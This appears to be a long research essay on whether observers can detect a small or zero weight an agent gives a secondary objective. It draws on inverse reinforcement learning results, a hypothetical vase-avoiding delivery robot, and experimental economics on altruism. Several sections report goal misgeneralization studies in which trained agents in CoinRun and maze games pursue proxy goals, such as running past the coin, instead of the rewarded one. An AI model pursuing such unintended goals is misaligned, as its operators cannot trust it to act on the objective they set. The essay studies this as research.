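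A single environment can be enough if the observer sees the agent act under two discount factors and the available actions differ enough in where they lead. This can reveal a secondary objective that consists entirely of potential shaping. Suppose R2 is the shaping term for γ = 0.9, with Φ equal to 1 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else. The robot collects 0.9 when it enters the hallway and −1 when it leaves one step later. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the weight has no effect on behavior. At γ = 0.5, the total is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so a positive weight w adds 0.4w to the value of going through the hallway. An engineer may be able to change a planning program's discount factor, but nobody can change a person's so directly.

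The same paper proves that if some variable evolves independently of the agent and everything else, observers cannot recover an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant, from any number of environments. Productivity shocks are such a variable in the paper's model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The model has 400 states, and its table has rank 552 rather than the required 799. But the reward becomes fully identifiable if it is assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and investment). An observer who knows R1 and R2 and seeks only w has a similar advantage.

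The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the agent's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that relying on it can badly mislead an observer with limited data. In their example, an agent likes one of two states. Its actions do not affect the next state in the first environment and have only a tiny effect in the second. The pair satisfies the rank condition, however small that effect is. Yet the opposite reward, under which the agent dislikes that state, fits the agent's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. A policy based on that opposite reward performs poorly in a third environment, where actions matter.

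They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle between the sets of reward changes that each environment hides. Their bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(angle/2), so it is about 92 times larger at 0.1 radians than at 1 radian. They also prove that a reward learned in one environment predicts behavior well in sufficiently similar ones. This helps with prediction but not with detecting a small weight, because a zero-weight model that fits the robot's behavior in one building will probably also fit its behavior in a slightly different one.

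*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a rule for choosing the next environment. The observer first tries every available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to provide the most information about what is still uncertain. After the initial pass through the environments, the loss from using the learned reward in any of them falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, a further error can remain that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because some parts of the reward may affect behavior there but not in any available environment.

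When Villin and colleagues applied the rule to 100 random mazes, it often chose mazes whose goals the agent could not reach. Such a maze can be informative because the agent's main goals no longer affect its choices. The agent moved at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preferences among the other squares. A building where delivery is impossible would test the robot in the same way, since only the vase could influence its route.

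A measured weight is useful mainly for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make such predictions for agents that randomize deliberately. Observers usually estimate the reward in one environment and treat that estimate as exact in the next, so any error carries over into the prediction. Solving for both environments together removes the main effect of that error, but the data must cover the situations the agent will meet in the new environment.

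### Outcomes the agent has never faced

In an environment where no action can break a vase, the robot's behavior fits any reward for breaking one. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Even if the observer knows the average reward of every action in one environment, an action's average reward could be any number in a second environment where the action's outcome probabilities differ at all.

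For each action, the proof only requires the rewards for the possible outcomes to satisfy two equations. Their average must equal the known value under the old probabilities and an arbitrary value under the new ones. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so some set of rewards always satisfies both equations.

For example, suppose the short route breaks the vase half the time and has an average reward of 10. The table shows three reward functions that fit these numbers equally well, and what each implies if a sturdier vase breaks 40% of the time.

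| Reward if vase survives | Reward if vase breaks | Average at 50% breakage | Average at 40% breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 110 | −90 | 10 | 30 |

Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the ambiguity disappears, but the observer has then assumed that breaking the vase makes no difference beyond the action itself. It is better if the observer knows R2 and has to find only the number w. Finding w requires an environment where the robot's choice changes the probability that a vase breaks.

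### A test protocol for the robot

The threshold weight is the primary loss divided by the secondary gain, so the observer can lower it by shortening the long route, adding a bonus for taking it, or putting more vases at risk.

| Building | Short route | Long route | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 + w | 1 |
| Shorter detour | 10 | 9.9 + w | 0.1 |
| Bonus of 0.99 on long route | 10 | 9.99 + w | 0.01 |
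| 100 vases on short route | 10 | 9 + 100w | 0.01 |
| 100 vases and bonus of 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 + 100w | 0.001 |

The bonus of 0.99 and the 100 vases lower the threshold equally, but the test with vases is less sensitive to errors in the observer's estimate of the primary returns. Suppose the observer has underestimated the long route's primary return by 0.02. With the bonus, the long route actually earns 10.01, so even a robot with zero weight takes it. With 100 vases, the gap is 0.98 instead of 1, and a robot with zero weight still takes the short route. Using more vases also helps when the robot makes mistakes. If β is 1 and w is 0.01, the number of choices needed to detect the weight falls from about 399,000 with one vase to about 40 with 100.

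However, 100 vases must be worth 100 times as much to the robot as one. If R2 only records whether any vase broke, adding vases does not lower the threshold at all. They could also get in the robot's way and slow the delivery, which would make the long route more attractive even at zero weight. A full test could go as follows:

1. With no vases in the building, raise the bonus on the long route until the robot switches to it. This measures the primary gap, which should be 1.
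2. Put 100 vases on the short route and find the new switching point. A robot with w = 0.002 now switches at a bonus of 0.8, because 100 vases are worth 0.2 to it.
3. Replace the vases with 100 plastic bottles of the same size and weight. If the switching point stays at 0.8, the robot was avoiding obstacles.
4. Move the vases to the long route. A robot that cares about them should now need a bonus of more than 1.

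The weight w is the change between the first two steps divided by the number of vases. If the observer can locate each switching point to within 0.01, the error in w is at most 0.0002.

High stakes also separate a small weight from lexical priority. If vases have any positive weight, enough of them will outweigh one unit of delivery return, but no number of vases will change the choice of a robot that gives delivery lexical priority. Separating lexical priority from zero weight still requires a tie in delivery return.

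| Robot | Tie, one vase | Gap of 1, 100 vases | Gap of 1, 1,000 vases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | Either route | Short | Short |
| w = 0.005 | Long | Short | Long |
| w = 0.02 | Long | Long | Long |
| Lexical priority | Long | Short | Short |

The observer would learn nothing from many changes to the building. Adding the same bonus or the same number of vases to both routes doesn't change the gap. Doubling both the delivery reward and the number of vases leaves the threshold at 1. An observer who already knows that w is below 0.1 can predict what a perfectly optimal robot will choose at a threshold of 0.5. More generally, the rank conditions for multiple environments imply that observing the agent in a third environment adds no information if the first two already determine how it will act there.

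### Establishing a positive weight and establishing zero

A single trade-off can show that a weight is positive. If a perfectly optimal robot gives up 1 unit of delivery return to save 100 vases, and the controls rule out obstacles and habits as explanations, its weight per vase is at least 0.01.

No series of trade-offs can establish a weight of zero. Suppose the observer halves the threshold with each test, from 1/2 down to 1/1,024, and the robot takes the short route in all ten tests. The weight is then at most about 0.001, which the tenth test alone would have shown. Further halvings would lower this limit, but some positive weights would always remain below it. To rule them all out, the observer would need to see the robot break a vase when the two routes are otherwise exactly tied.

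How strongly ten such results favor zero depends on which positive weights seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% probability that the weight is exactly zero. If the other 50% is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ten tests raise the probability of zero to 99.9%. If it is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from one millionth to 1, they raise it only to about 67%, because about half of the probability assigned to positive weights falls on weights too small for the tests to detect.

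An upper limit on the weight is often all an observer needs. A robot with a weight of at most 0.001 will give up no more than 0.1 of delivery return to save 100 vases, so a zero-weight model predicts its behavior well at those stakes. But the model can fail badly at higher stakes. A robot with a weight of 0.0005 would abandon the delivery if more than 20,000 vases were at risk.

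## Experiments on artificial agents with known rewards

Researchers who set an agent's reward can check an observer's inference against the truth. Amin and Singh tested their method for choosing environments this way. They used a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid, where the observer could build walls to make mazes. One square, picked at random, was worth 10 to the agent, five others were worth 1, and the other 94 were worth nothing. In each maze, the observer saw which action the agent would take in every square and then estimated all 100 rewards.

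If the primary objective is to reach the main square, worth 10, each lesser square has a weight of 0.1. Amin and Singh used a discount factor of 0.8, so the agent settles in a lesser square only if the main square is at least 11 steps farther away (0.8¹¹ is about 0.09). In a grid without walls, only about 13% of pairs of squares are that far apart. Walls can lengthen or block the route to the main square.

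The table shows the largest error in any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the observer chose mazes | Mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Best random method | 25 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive method | 16 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive method | 25 | 0.27 |

For the single-maze result, Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with ten settings of the estimator and kept the best combination. Even that combination did worse than ignoring the agent and guessing 5 for every square, which would never be off by more than 5. In each round, the adaptive method used the greedy rule described earlier to choose among ten random mazes.

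An error below 0.5 is enough to tell squares worth 1 from worthless ones, because every square worth 1 then gets an estimate above 0.5 and every worthless square gets one below it. With an error of 0.97, a square worth 1 could appear to be worth 0.03. Only the adaptive method had an average error below 0.5. Its standard error of 0.03 implies a spread of about 0.14 between runs, so its error may occasionally have exceeded 0.5. The random method's results varied about eight times as much, so some of its runs probably had errors below 0.5, but an observer who didn't know the true rewards couldn't have told which.

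### How an estimator can manufacture a zero

Several reward functions still fit the agent's behavior after 25 mazes. To pick one, Amin and Singh combined the preference for wide margins with the penalty on non-zero rewards, and set the penalty at 0.5 per unit of reward. When they raised the penalty to about 1, the estimated reward fell to zero in every square.

The collapse is sudden because doubling all the rewards doubles both the margins and the total penalty. If the margins outweigh the penalty for some reward function, the rule scales that function up to the limit of the allowed range. If no function meets that condition, the best score is zero, which a reward of zero everywhere achieves. The observer would then report that the agent wants nothing, although its behavior had not changed. Results were similar for all penalties well below 1, so the choice of 0.5 doesn't explain the adaptive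 method's success.

A penalty can also remove one small weight and leave everything else in place. Suppose an observer measures the delivery robot's weight on vases as 0.3, with some error, and an estimator then picks the non-negative w that minimizes

(w − 0.3)²/2 + cw,

where c is the penalty. The answer is 0.3 − c, or zero if c is 0.3 or more. Any measured weight up to c therefore becomes exactly zero. Changing the units changes the result. If the observer counts in hundredths of a vase, the same weight is 0.003 and the same c penalizes it 100 times less. With c = 0.3, the estimator reports zero when it counts whole vases and the equivalent of 0.297 per vase when it counts hundredths.

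Some statisticians interpret such a penalty as a prior probability distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially. Under this prior, as under a uniform one, the probability that the weight is exactly zero is zero, so an observer who accepted the prior could never conclude from an estimate of zero that the weight is probably zero.

Dropping the penalty and treating all rewards as equally likely doesn't make the estimate neutral. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that a uniform prior over rewards favors some policies over others. Suppose a robot chooses between a room with two exits and a room with one, and only the exits carry rewards. If all three rewards come from the same uniform distribution, the best exit is in the first room two times out of three, so the observer expects the robot to favor that room before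 seeing it act.

### When a preference for zeros is justified

An observer may have good independent reasons to expect zero rewards. In Amin and Singh's grid, 94 of the 100 squares had no reward, so an observer who knew this should start with odds of about 16 to 1 against any particular square having one. But the observer would need to learn those odds from something other than the agent's behavior, and strong enough evidence should overturn them.

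Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume a different kind of sparsity, in which an agent's reward can be non-zero everywhere but seldom changes over time. For example, an agent might explore for a while, become thirsty and head for water, and then go home. They prove that their algorithm finds the reward with the fewest changes among those that fit the behavior of a maximum-causal-entropy agent.

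In the test, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid for 50 steps, during which its reward changed five times. The table shows averages over ten reward functions.

| Runs observed | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 3.5 |
| 4 million | 4.8 |
| 8 million | 5.0 |

The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy, but missed some with less data, because it allows for sampling error by accepting any reward that predicts the agent's choices to within some margin. If the agent visits all squares and uses all five actions about equally often, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 0.14 in the logarithm of each choice probability for 200,000 runs, and about 0.02 for 8 million. The changes in reward were random, with a maximum that rose from 0.1 to 0.4, so many fell inside the wider margin.

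An estimator that minimized the number of non-zero weights would likewise set a small weight to zero until the data ruled zero out. That default is sensible for someone who wants the simplest adequate description of an agent, and in this test the assumption of rare changes was true by design. But the default doesn't justify concluding that a weight is zero when the data could not have revealed a small one.

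### Recovering the weights on several objectives

In another simulation, Shehab and colleagues gave the agent two objectives, a home square and a water square, with weights that drifted at random. Their method located both squares without being given them in advance and tracked how each weight rose and fell. The recovered reward also predicted behavior in a grid with new barriers almost as well as the true reward did, with a log-likelihood of −1.252 compared with −1.250.

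However, they standardized both the recovered and the true weights before comparing them, which removes the average level and the scale. After this step, a weight that varies around 0.01 can look the same as one that varies around zero. The comparison therefore shows that the method can follow changes in a weight, but not that it can tell a small weight from none.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) recovers objectives from a simulated expert's feedback. With two objectives, reaching a target square and reaching the top row of a grid, the method recovers each up to an added constant, but a separate step is needed to identify which is which. It recovered the target's reward almost exactly. With three objectives, it recovers them only up to a rotation, which can mix one objective with another. Asking whether the expert gives a particular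 objective zero weight then makes sense only if the observer can specify that objective in advance.

Amin and Singh's mazes are thus the most direct of these tests. They involve a weight of 0.1, an agent that never errs and an observer who sees its whole policy. At a weight of 0.01, the main square would have to be at least 21 steps farther away than the lesser one, which is impossible in a grid of this size without walls.

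### Agents that run past the coin

Researchers set the reward used to train a neural network by reinforcement learning, but the trained agent may not pursue it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

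The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

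The training levels could not separate the two goals, because an agent reached the coin exactly when it reached the end. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and randomizing more levels reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

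Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often agents in *CoinRun* collected a randomly placed coin. They were promoting their company's training method, but their figures also provide a scale for judging the standard agent.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.5% |
| Standard, trained with the coin at the end | 59.1% |
| Trained to value the end and the coin equally | 65.4% |
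| Trained to value only the coin | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin still gets it more than half the time, because the coin is often in its path. Even an agent trained to seek only the coin gets it just 16 percentage points more often, so the collection rate is a crude measure of how much an agent values the coin.

The standard agent's lead of 3.6 points over the random one is too large to be chance, since the sampling error over 50,000 levels is about 0.2 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent may simply be better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than that policy did, even with no randomization in training. If that policy otherwise moves like the trained agents, survival skills can't explain the difference, and the coin had some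 small influence.

### Zero weight or a high threshold?

Suppose an agent's primary objective is to reach the end of the level and its secondary objective is to get the coin, each worth 1 before weighting. If the agent runs past the coin, what we can infer depends on how much it would lose by stopping for it. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 10-step detour would reduce the value of reaching the end by about 1%. An optimal agent that refused such a detour would give the coin a weight below about 0.01.

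But in their training levels, collecting the coin ended the level. If collecting it also ends the level when the coin is halfway along, an agent that takes the coin never reaches the end. With the end 100 steps beyond the coin, the threshold weight is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.9. An agent could then value the coin almost as much as the end and still run past it.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a more informative case, in which their standard agent had reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent. If its goal was to reach the end, it had nothing left to gain by staying at the wall and would have lost nothing by turning back. Even a small weight on the coin would then have made an optimal agent turn back, so an optimal agent that stayed would give the coin zero weight.

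Two things weaken that conclusion. First, the agent's goal may have been to stay as far right as possible, and turning back would work against that goal. Langosco and colleagues found evidence for this when they let agents walk through the end wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Second, training levels ended when the agent reached the wall, so training never covered what to do next. The agent may have had no useful response, whatever its goal.

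Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts: an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the coin's presence made no significant difference to the critic's estimate. This is consistent with zero weight on the coin, but noise could hide a small effect, and maps of which pixels influenced the critic occasionally highlighted the coin. The critic's estimates were highest for positions just before the end wall, but the actor kept going through the wall. The two parts therefore seem to have different goals, and the weight on the coin may differ between them.

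### Weights that depend on the situation

Sometimes an agent that seems to give a goal no weight turns out to give it some when researchers test more situations. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where it was always in or near the top right corner. At test time the agent often went to the corner and ignored the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region in that corner. The agent went to the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

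A model with three distances as inputs correctly predicted which way the agent went 82% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps to it. If an agent maximized R1 + wR2 with one fixed weight, the number of steps would affect its choices, because discounting depends on steps, but straight-line distance through walls would not. This agent responded more strongly to cheese that was close by on the screen, so an observer who tested it only with distant cheese might have estimated its weight on cheese as zero.

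Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the network that track the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The cheese's position therefore affects the agent's decisions, so the agent must give the cheese some weight in at least some situations.

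In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents gave weight to keys, which carried no reward. The agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agents needed every key to earn the most reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An observer would infer a positive weight on keys, which may be correct about the agents, but the reward they were trained on gave keys zero weight.

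### How often training must separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of randomized levels between zero and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) covered this range using three simpler maze games. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, counting training levels in which the intended goal and the easier substitute called for different behavior.

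| Game | Substitute goal | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents tended to pursue the substitute. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore no general rule.

A small share of such levels affects training in much the same way as a small weight. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the goals call for different behavior in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the cheese in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can leave such an agent unchanged. The agent could then still behave as if the cheese were worth nothing, even though the reward gave the cheese its full value in every level. Training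 could also leave the robot trained on a small weight for vases unchanged for the same reason.

They also tested a remedy similar to Amin and Singh's adaptive choice of mazes. During training, a second program looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent then trains on those levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, those are the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In the corner game, every version of this method worked at a share of 1%, where standard training failed. The strongest version, which calculated the exact shortfall in each level, worked in all three games even at 0.001%. In the keys and chests game, the same program did worse than standard training when it estimated the shortfall from experience.

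Some agents always went for the cheese and some ignored it, but others went for it only some of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. As the share of informative training levels rose, the mouse reached the cheese in more of these positions. A test with only one position could therefore have made the same mouse seem to give the cheese no weight or a great deal, depending on the position.

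An agent's training history might help an observer choose which positions to test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to pursue one object and then, in some cases, a different one. It models their goals as a few hidden variables that change predictably during training, an idea borrowed from psychological theories of how animals learn associations. An observer with a reliable model of this kind could estimate, before running any test, how much weight the agent probably still gives the first object.

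## Experiments on people with small or zero concern for others

Experimental economists face the same problem when they try to measure how much weight people give to a stranger's earnings. Someone who keeps all the money may not care about the stranger at all, or may care too little to cover the cost of helping. The primary objective is the chooser's own payoff, and the secondary objective is the stranger's payoff. Both are in money, so the weight w is the most the chooser would give up for each extra dollar the stranger receives.

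### Free help and cheap help

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) offered 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley simple choices for real money. A hundred units were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona. In one choice, the chooser received 400 units either way and decided whether another, anonymous participant received 400 or 750. In another, giving the other participant the extra 350 units reduced the chooser's payoff from 400 to 375, so the threshold weight for helping was 25/350, or about 0.07.

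In some versions the stranger moved first, and could either take a fixed outcome or let the chooser decide.

| What the stranger had turned down | Cost of helping | Choosers | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior move (Berkeley) | 0 | 26 | 69% |
| 750 for the stranger, 0 for the chooser (Barcelona) | 0 | 36 | 94% |
| 550 each (Barcelona) | 0 | 36 | 67% |
| No prior move (Barcelona) | 25 | 48 | 48% |
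| No prior move (Berkeley) | 25 | 32 | 50% |
| 725 to 800 for the stranger, 0 for the chooser (three games) | 25 | 120 | 38% |
| 550 each (Barcelona) | 25 | 44 | 7% |
| 550 each (Berkeley) | 25 | 22 | 18% |

In Berkeley, with no prior move, 69% helped for free and 50% helped at a cost of 25. The 19-point difference could come from people who give others a weight between 0 and 0.07, or from people with zero weight who happened to pick the generous option when it cost them nothing. It may also be chance, because with groups this small the difference has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

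The free choice alone doesn't show how many people have zero weight. Suppose that nobody has a negative weight and that everyone with zero weight chooses at random with even odds. The 31% who refused would then be half of the zero-weight group, so that group would make up 62% of the choosers. If people with zero weight chose in some other way, the same data would imply a different percentage. Each participant made each choice only once, so the experiment can't distinguish habitual choices from random ones.

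The weight also depended on how the stranger had behaved. When the stranger had turned down an equal split in the hope of getting more, the share who paid to help fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. An observer who saw only those games would have concluded that most people give others a weight below 0.07.

### Why some people turn down free help

If an agent cannot give its secondary objective a negative weight, passing up a free gain on that objective shows that the weight is zero. People, however, can give a negative weight to another person's payoff. A chooser who accepts the outcome with 750 for the stranger ends up with 350 less than the stranger, and some people would rather prevent that.

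Charness and Rabin therefore use two weights, one for when the chooser is ahead and one for when the chooser is behind. In their model, the chooser maximizes

(1 − s) × own payoff + s × stranger's payoff,

where s takes one value when the chooser has more and another when the chooser has less. Dividing by 1 − s turns this into the familiar form, with w = s/(1 − s). Someone who dislikes inequality has a positive s when ahead and a negative s when behind. A competitive person has a negative s in both positions.

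Two choices with the same price show how much it matters whether the chooser ends up behind the stranger. In each, the chooser could give up 100 units to give the stranger 400, so the threshold weight was 0.25. When helping changed the payoffs from 200 for the stranger and 700 for the chooser to 600 each, 73% of 22 people helped. When it changed them from 300 for the stranger and 600 for the chooser to 700 and 500, only 33% of 36 did. Charness and Rabin find the difference far too large for chance, though the first group was in Berkeley and the second in Barcelona. Someone who dislikes inequality might refuse to help for free in one game and give up 100 units to give the stranger 400 in another. An observer who assumed a single weight would infer from the refusal that it was at most 0 and from the gift that it was at least 0.25.

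Retaliation can also make the weight negative. In two other games, the stranger first made a move that left the chooser at least 500 units worse off. The chooser could then help the stranger without losing anything, and the help would only have made their payoffs equal, but about a third of choosers refused.

An average weight can hide differences between people. Charness and Rabin fitted one pair of weights to 903 choices, treating the choosers as Boltzmann-rational. When the chooser was ahead, the estimate of s was 0.42, which means giving up about 73 cents to raise a poorer stranger's payoff by a dollar. When the chooser was behind, the estimate was −0.01, with a standard error of about 0.02. This second estimate was near zero because positive and negative weights largely cancelled out. About half of the choosers had paid to help someone who would end up ahead of them, and about a third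 had refused to give such help even when it was free.

To separate a zero weight from a negative one, an experimenter can charge people for keeping the stranger's payoff down. Charness and Rabin report results from such an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf, with payoffs in pesetas:

| Option chosen (stranger, chooser) | Option rejected | What the choice did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 600 | 600, 600 | Helped for free | 67% |
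| 1,200, 600 | 625, 625 | Paid 25 to give 575 | 67% |
| 600, 600 | 1,200, 625 | Paid 25 to take away 600 | 12% |
| 400, 600 | 600, 600 | Took away 200 for free | 11% |

About as many people helped when it cost them 25 pesetas as when it was free. If many of those who helped for free had been indifferent and choosing at random, fewer people should have helped when it cost money. Most helpers therefore seem to have had a weight of at least 25/575 (about 0.04), and few people seem to have had a smaller positive weight.

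A third of people declined to help even when it cost them nothing, but only 12% paid 25 pesetas to hold the stranger back, which requires a weight below about −0.04. If nobody gave up the money both times, that leaves roughly 21% who took the extra 25 pesetas in both choices. Their weight lies between −0.04 and 0.04, and these choices don't show whether it is exactly zero. The last row suggests that about a third of the refusers were competitive, since they lowered the stranger's payoff even when the two payoffs were already equal.

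In a further variant, 108 choosers each received 600 and could set the stranger's payoff anywhere from 300 to 1,200. Almost three quarters chose 1,200, and only 7% chose a number between 600 and 1,200. That interval covers two thirds of the range, so if indifferent people picked evenly at random, no more than about 10% of the choosers could have been indifferent. But an indifferent person may well pick a number that stands out, such as the maximum or an equal split.

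### Varying the price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked people to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, and varied how many points a token was worth to each. If a token is worth 1 point to the giver and 3 to the stranger, the giver gives up a third of a point for each point the stranger receives, so the price of giving is 1/3. Andreoni's slides on the experiment, *Preferences for Altrusim*, list prices from 1/3 to 3 for all 176 participants, with 1/4 and 4 added in one of the five sessions.

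Assume a person maximizes their own payoff plus w times the stranger's. They give everything away when the price of giving is below w, and nothing when it is above w. A person who never gives therefore has a w of at most 1/3, or at most 1/4 in the session with the lower price. People with weights of 0.2 and 0 would make identical choices throughout the experiment.

Andreoni and Miller compared each person with three ideal types: one who maximizes their own payoff, one who maximizes the smaller of the two payoffs, and one who maximizes the total, which corresponds to w = 1. They classed 83 people, or 47%, as selfish. Of these, 40 matched the selfish type exactly and never gave anything. The other 43 sometimes gave, but their choices were closer to the selfish type than to the other two.

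The utility function that Andreoni and Miller fitted to those 43 people implies that they would give away less than 1% of their tokens at a price of 3, about 5% at a price of 1, and 23% at a price of 1/3. So about half of the people classed as selfish gave the stranger a positive weight, but this was easy to see only when giving was cheap. The other 40 might have started to give at a lower price. In Charness and Rabin's experiment, cheap help cost 0.07 per unit, less than a quarter of the lowest price that most of Andreoni and Miller's participants faced, and about half of the choosers paid it.

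These estimates make sense only if people's choices follow some stable objective. Andreoni and Miller found that over 98% of participants made choices consistent with maximizing a well-behaved utility function, so generosity was not just random error.

The session with the extra prices also tested for negative weights. Its 34 participants were given fixed numbers of points for themselves and a stranger, and each chose a single value for all the points, from 0 to 10 cents per point. Choosing less than 10 cents cost both people money. One participant did so when holding 130 points to the stranger's 10, and seven did when the numbers were reversed. Each cent those seven took off the value of a point cost them 10 cents and the stranger $1.30, which implies a weight below −1/13, or about −0.08. Andreoni concludes that having less than the other person matters most.

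In *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, Xue and Ohtsubo (2020) repeated the experiment with students in Japan, who all faced prices from 1/4 to 4.

| Experiment | Participants | Classed as selfish | Never gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 176 | 47% | 23% |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, up to 320 yen at stake | 78 | 16% | 9% |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, up to 1,600 yen at stake | 58 | 33% | 10% |

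The share of people classed as selfish doubled at the higher stakes, although the increase was not statistically significant. The share who never gave hardly changed, so much of the apparent increase in selfishness came from people who still gave something. Xue and Ohtsubo note that culture, field of study and the size of the stakes could each explain the difference from the original results. Even the 13 people who never gave could have given others any weight up to 1/4.

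### Letting people choose more than one option

In the experiments so far, someone who is indifferent between two options has to pick one. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, let participants pick as many options as they liked from each set. The options were four short paid tasks, such as adding numbers or correcting spelling, and a computer then drew one of the picked tasks at random for the participant to perform.

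In an adaptation of Savage's bonus test, participants earned a tiny bonus for each task they ticked. With two tasks and a bonus of up to 1 cent, ticking both earned 1 cent and ticking one earned half a cent, which the computer paid out by lottery. Insisting on one task therefore cost half a cent. Even someone whose preference between the tasks is worth up to 1 cent should tick both, since that carries only a 50% chance of getting the worse task.

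Participants chose from all 11 possible sets of two or more of the four tasks, both with and without the bonus. The bonus can make a faint preference look like indifference, but some indifference can go undetected without it. The table shows in how many of the six possible pairs people treated the two tasks as equally good, among participants whose choices fitted a consistent ranking.

| Bonus | Consistent participants | Average number of equal pairs |
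|---|---|---|
| None | 79 of 180 | 1.65 of 6 (28%) |
| Up to 1 cent | 72 of 180 | 2.89 of 6 (48%) |

The most reliable figure comes from the 33 people who ticked the same tasks with and without the bonus. All but one of them had a consistent ranking, and those rankings treated an average of 2.12 pairs of tasks as equal, or 35% of the pairs. Bouacida suspects that even fractions of a cent were large enough to hide some real preferences. Indifference became less common when participants had more information about the tasks, so some of it came from not knowing what the tasks were like, but it remained common even among people who had practiced each task before choosing.

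Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, used a penalty instead of a bonus. Participants saw 50 sets of options and ticked every option they would be happy with. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards. At the end, the experimenter drew one set and the participant made a final pick from it. Participants kept £2.40 in cash if they picked an option they had ticked, and lost £1.20 of it otherwise. Anyone who had ticked every option in the set received one of them at random, so people with a favorite had a reason not to tick everything.

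Half of the participants could also put off a choice for 30 pence, although waiting would give them no new information. The table covers the sets with two options.

| Group | Ticked one | Ticked both | Put off choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (138 people) | 84% | 16% | Not available |
| Could put off choosing (135 people) | 75% | 14% | 12% |

People ticked both options slightly less often when they could put off the decision, so some who ticked both were probably unable to compare the options rather than indifferent between them. In the latest summary of this experiment, from 2026, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* reports that 33% of participants are best described as maximizing a complete ranking, and another 22% as maximizing an incomplete one. None of the models fit the rest well.

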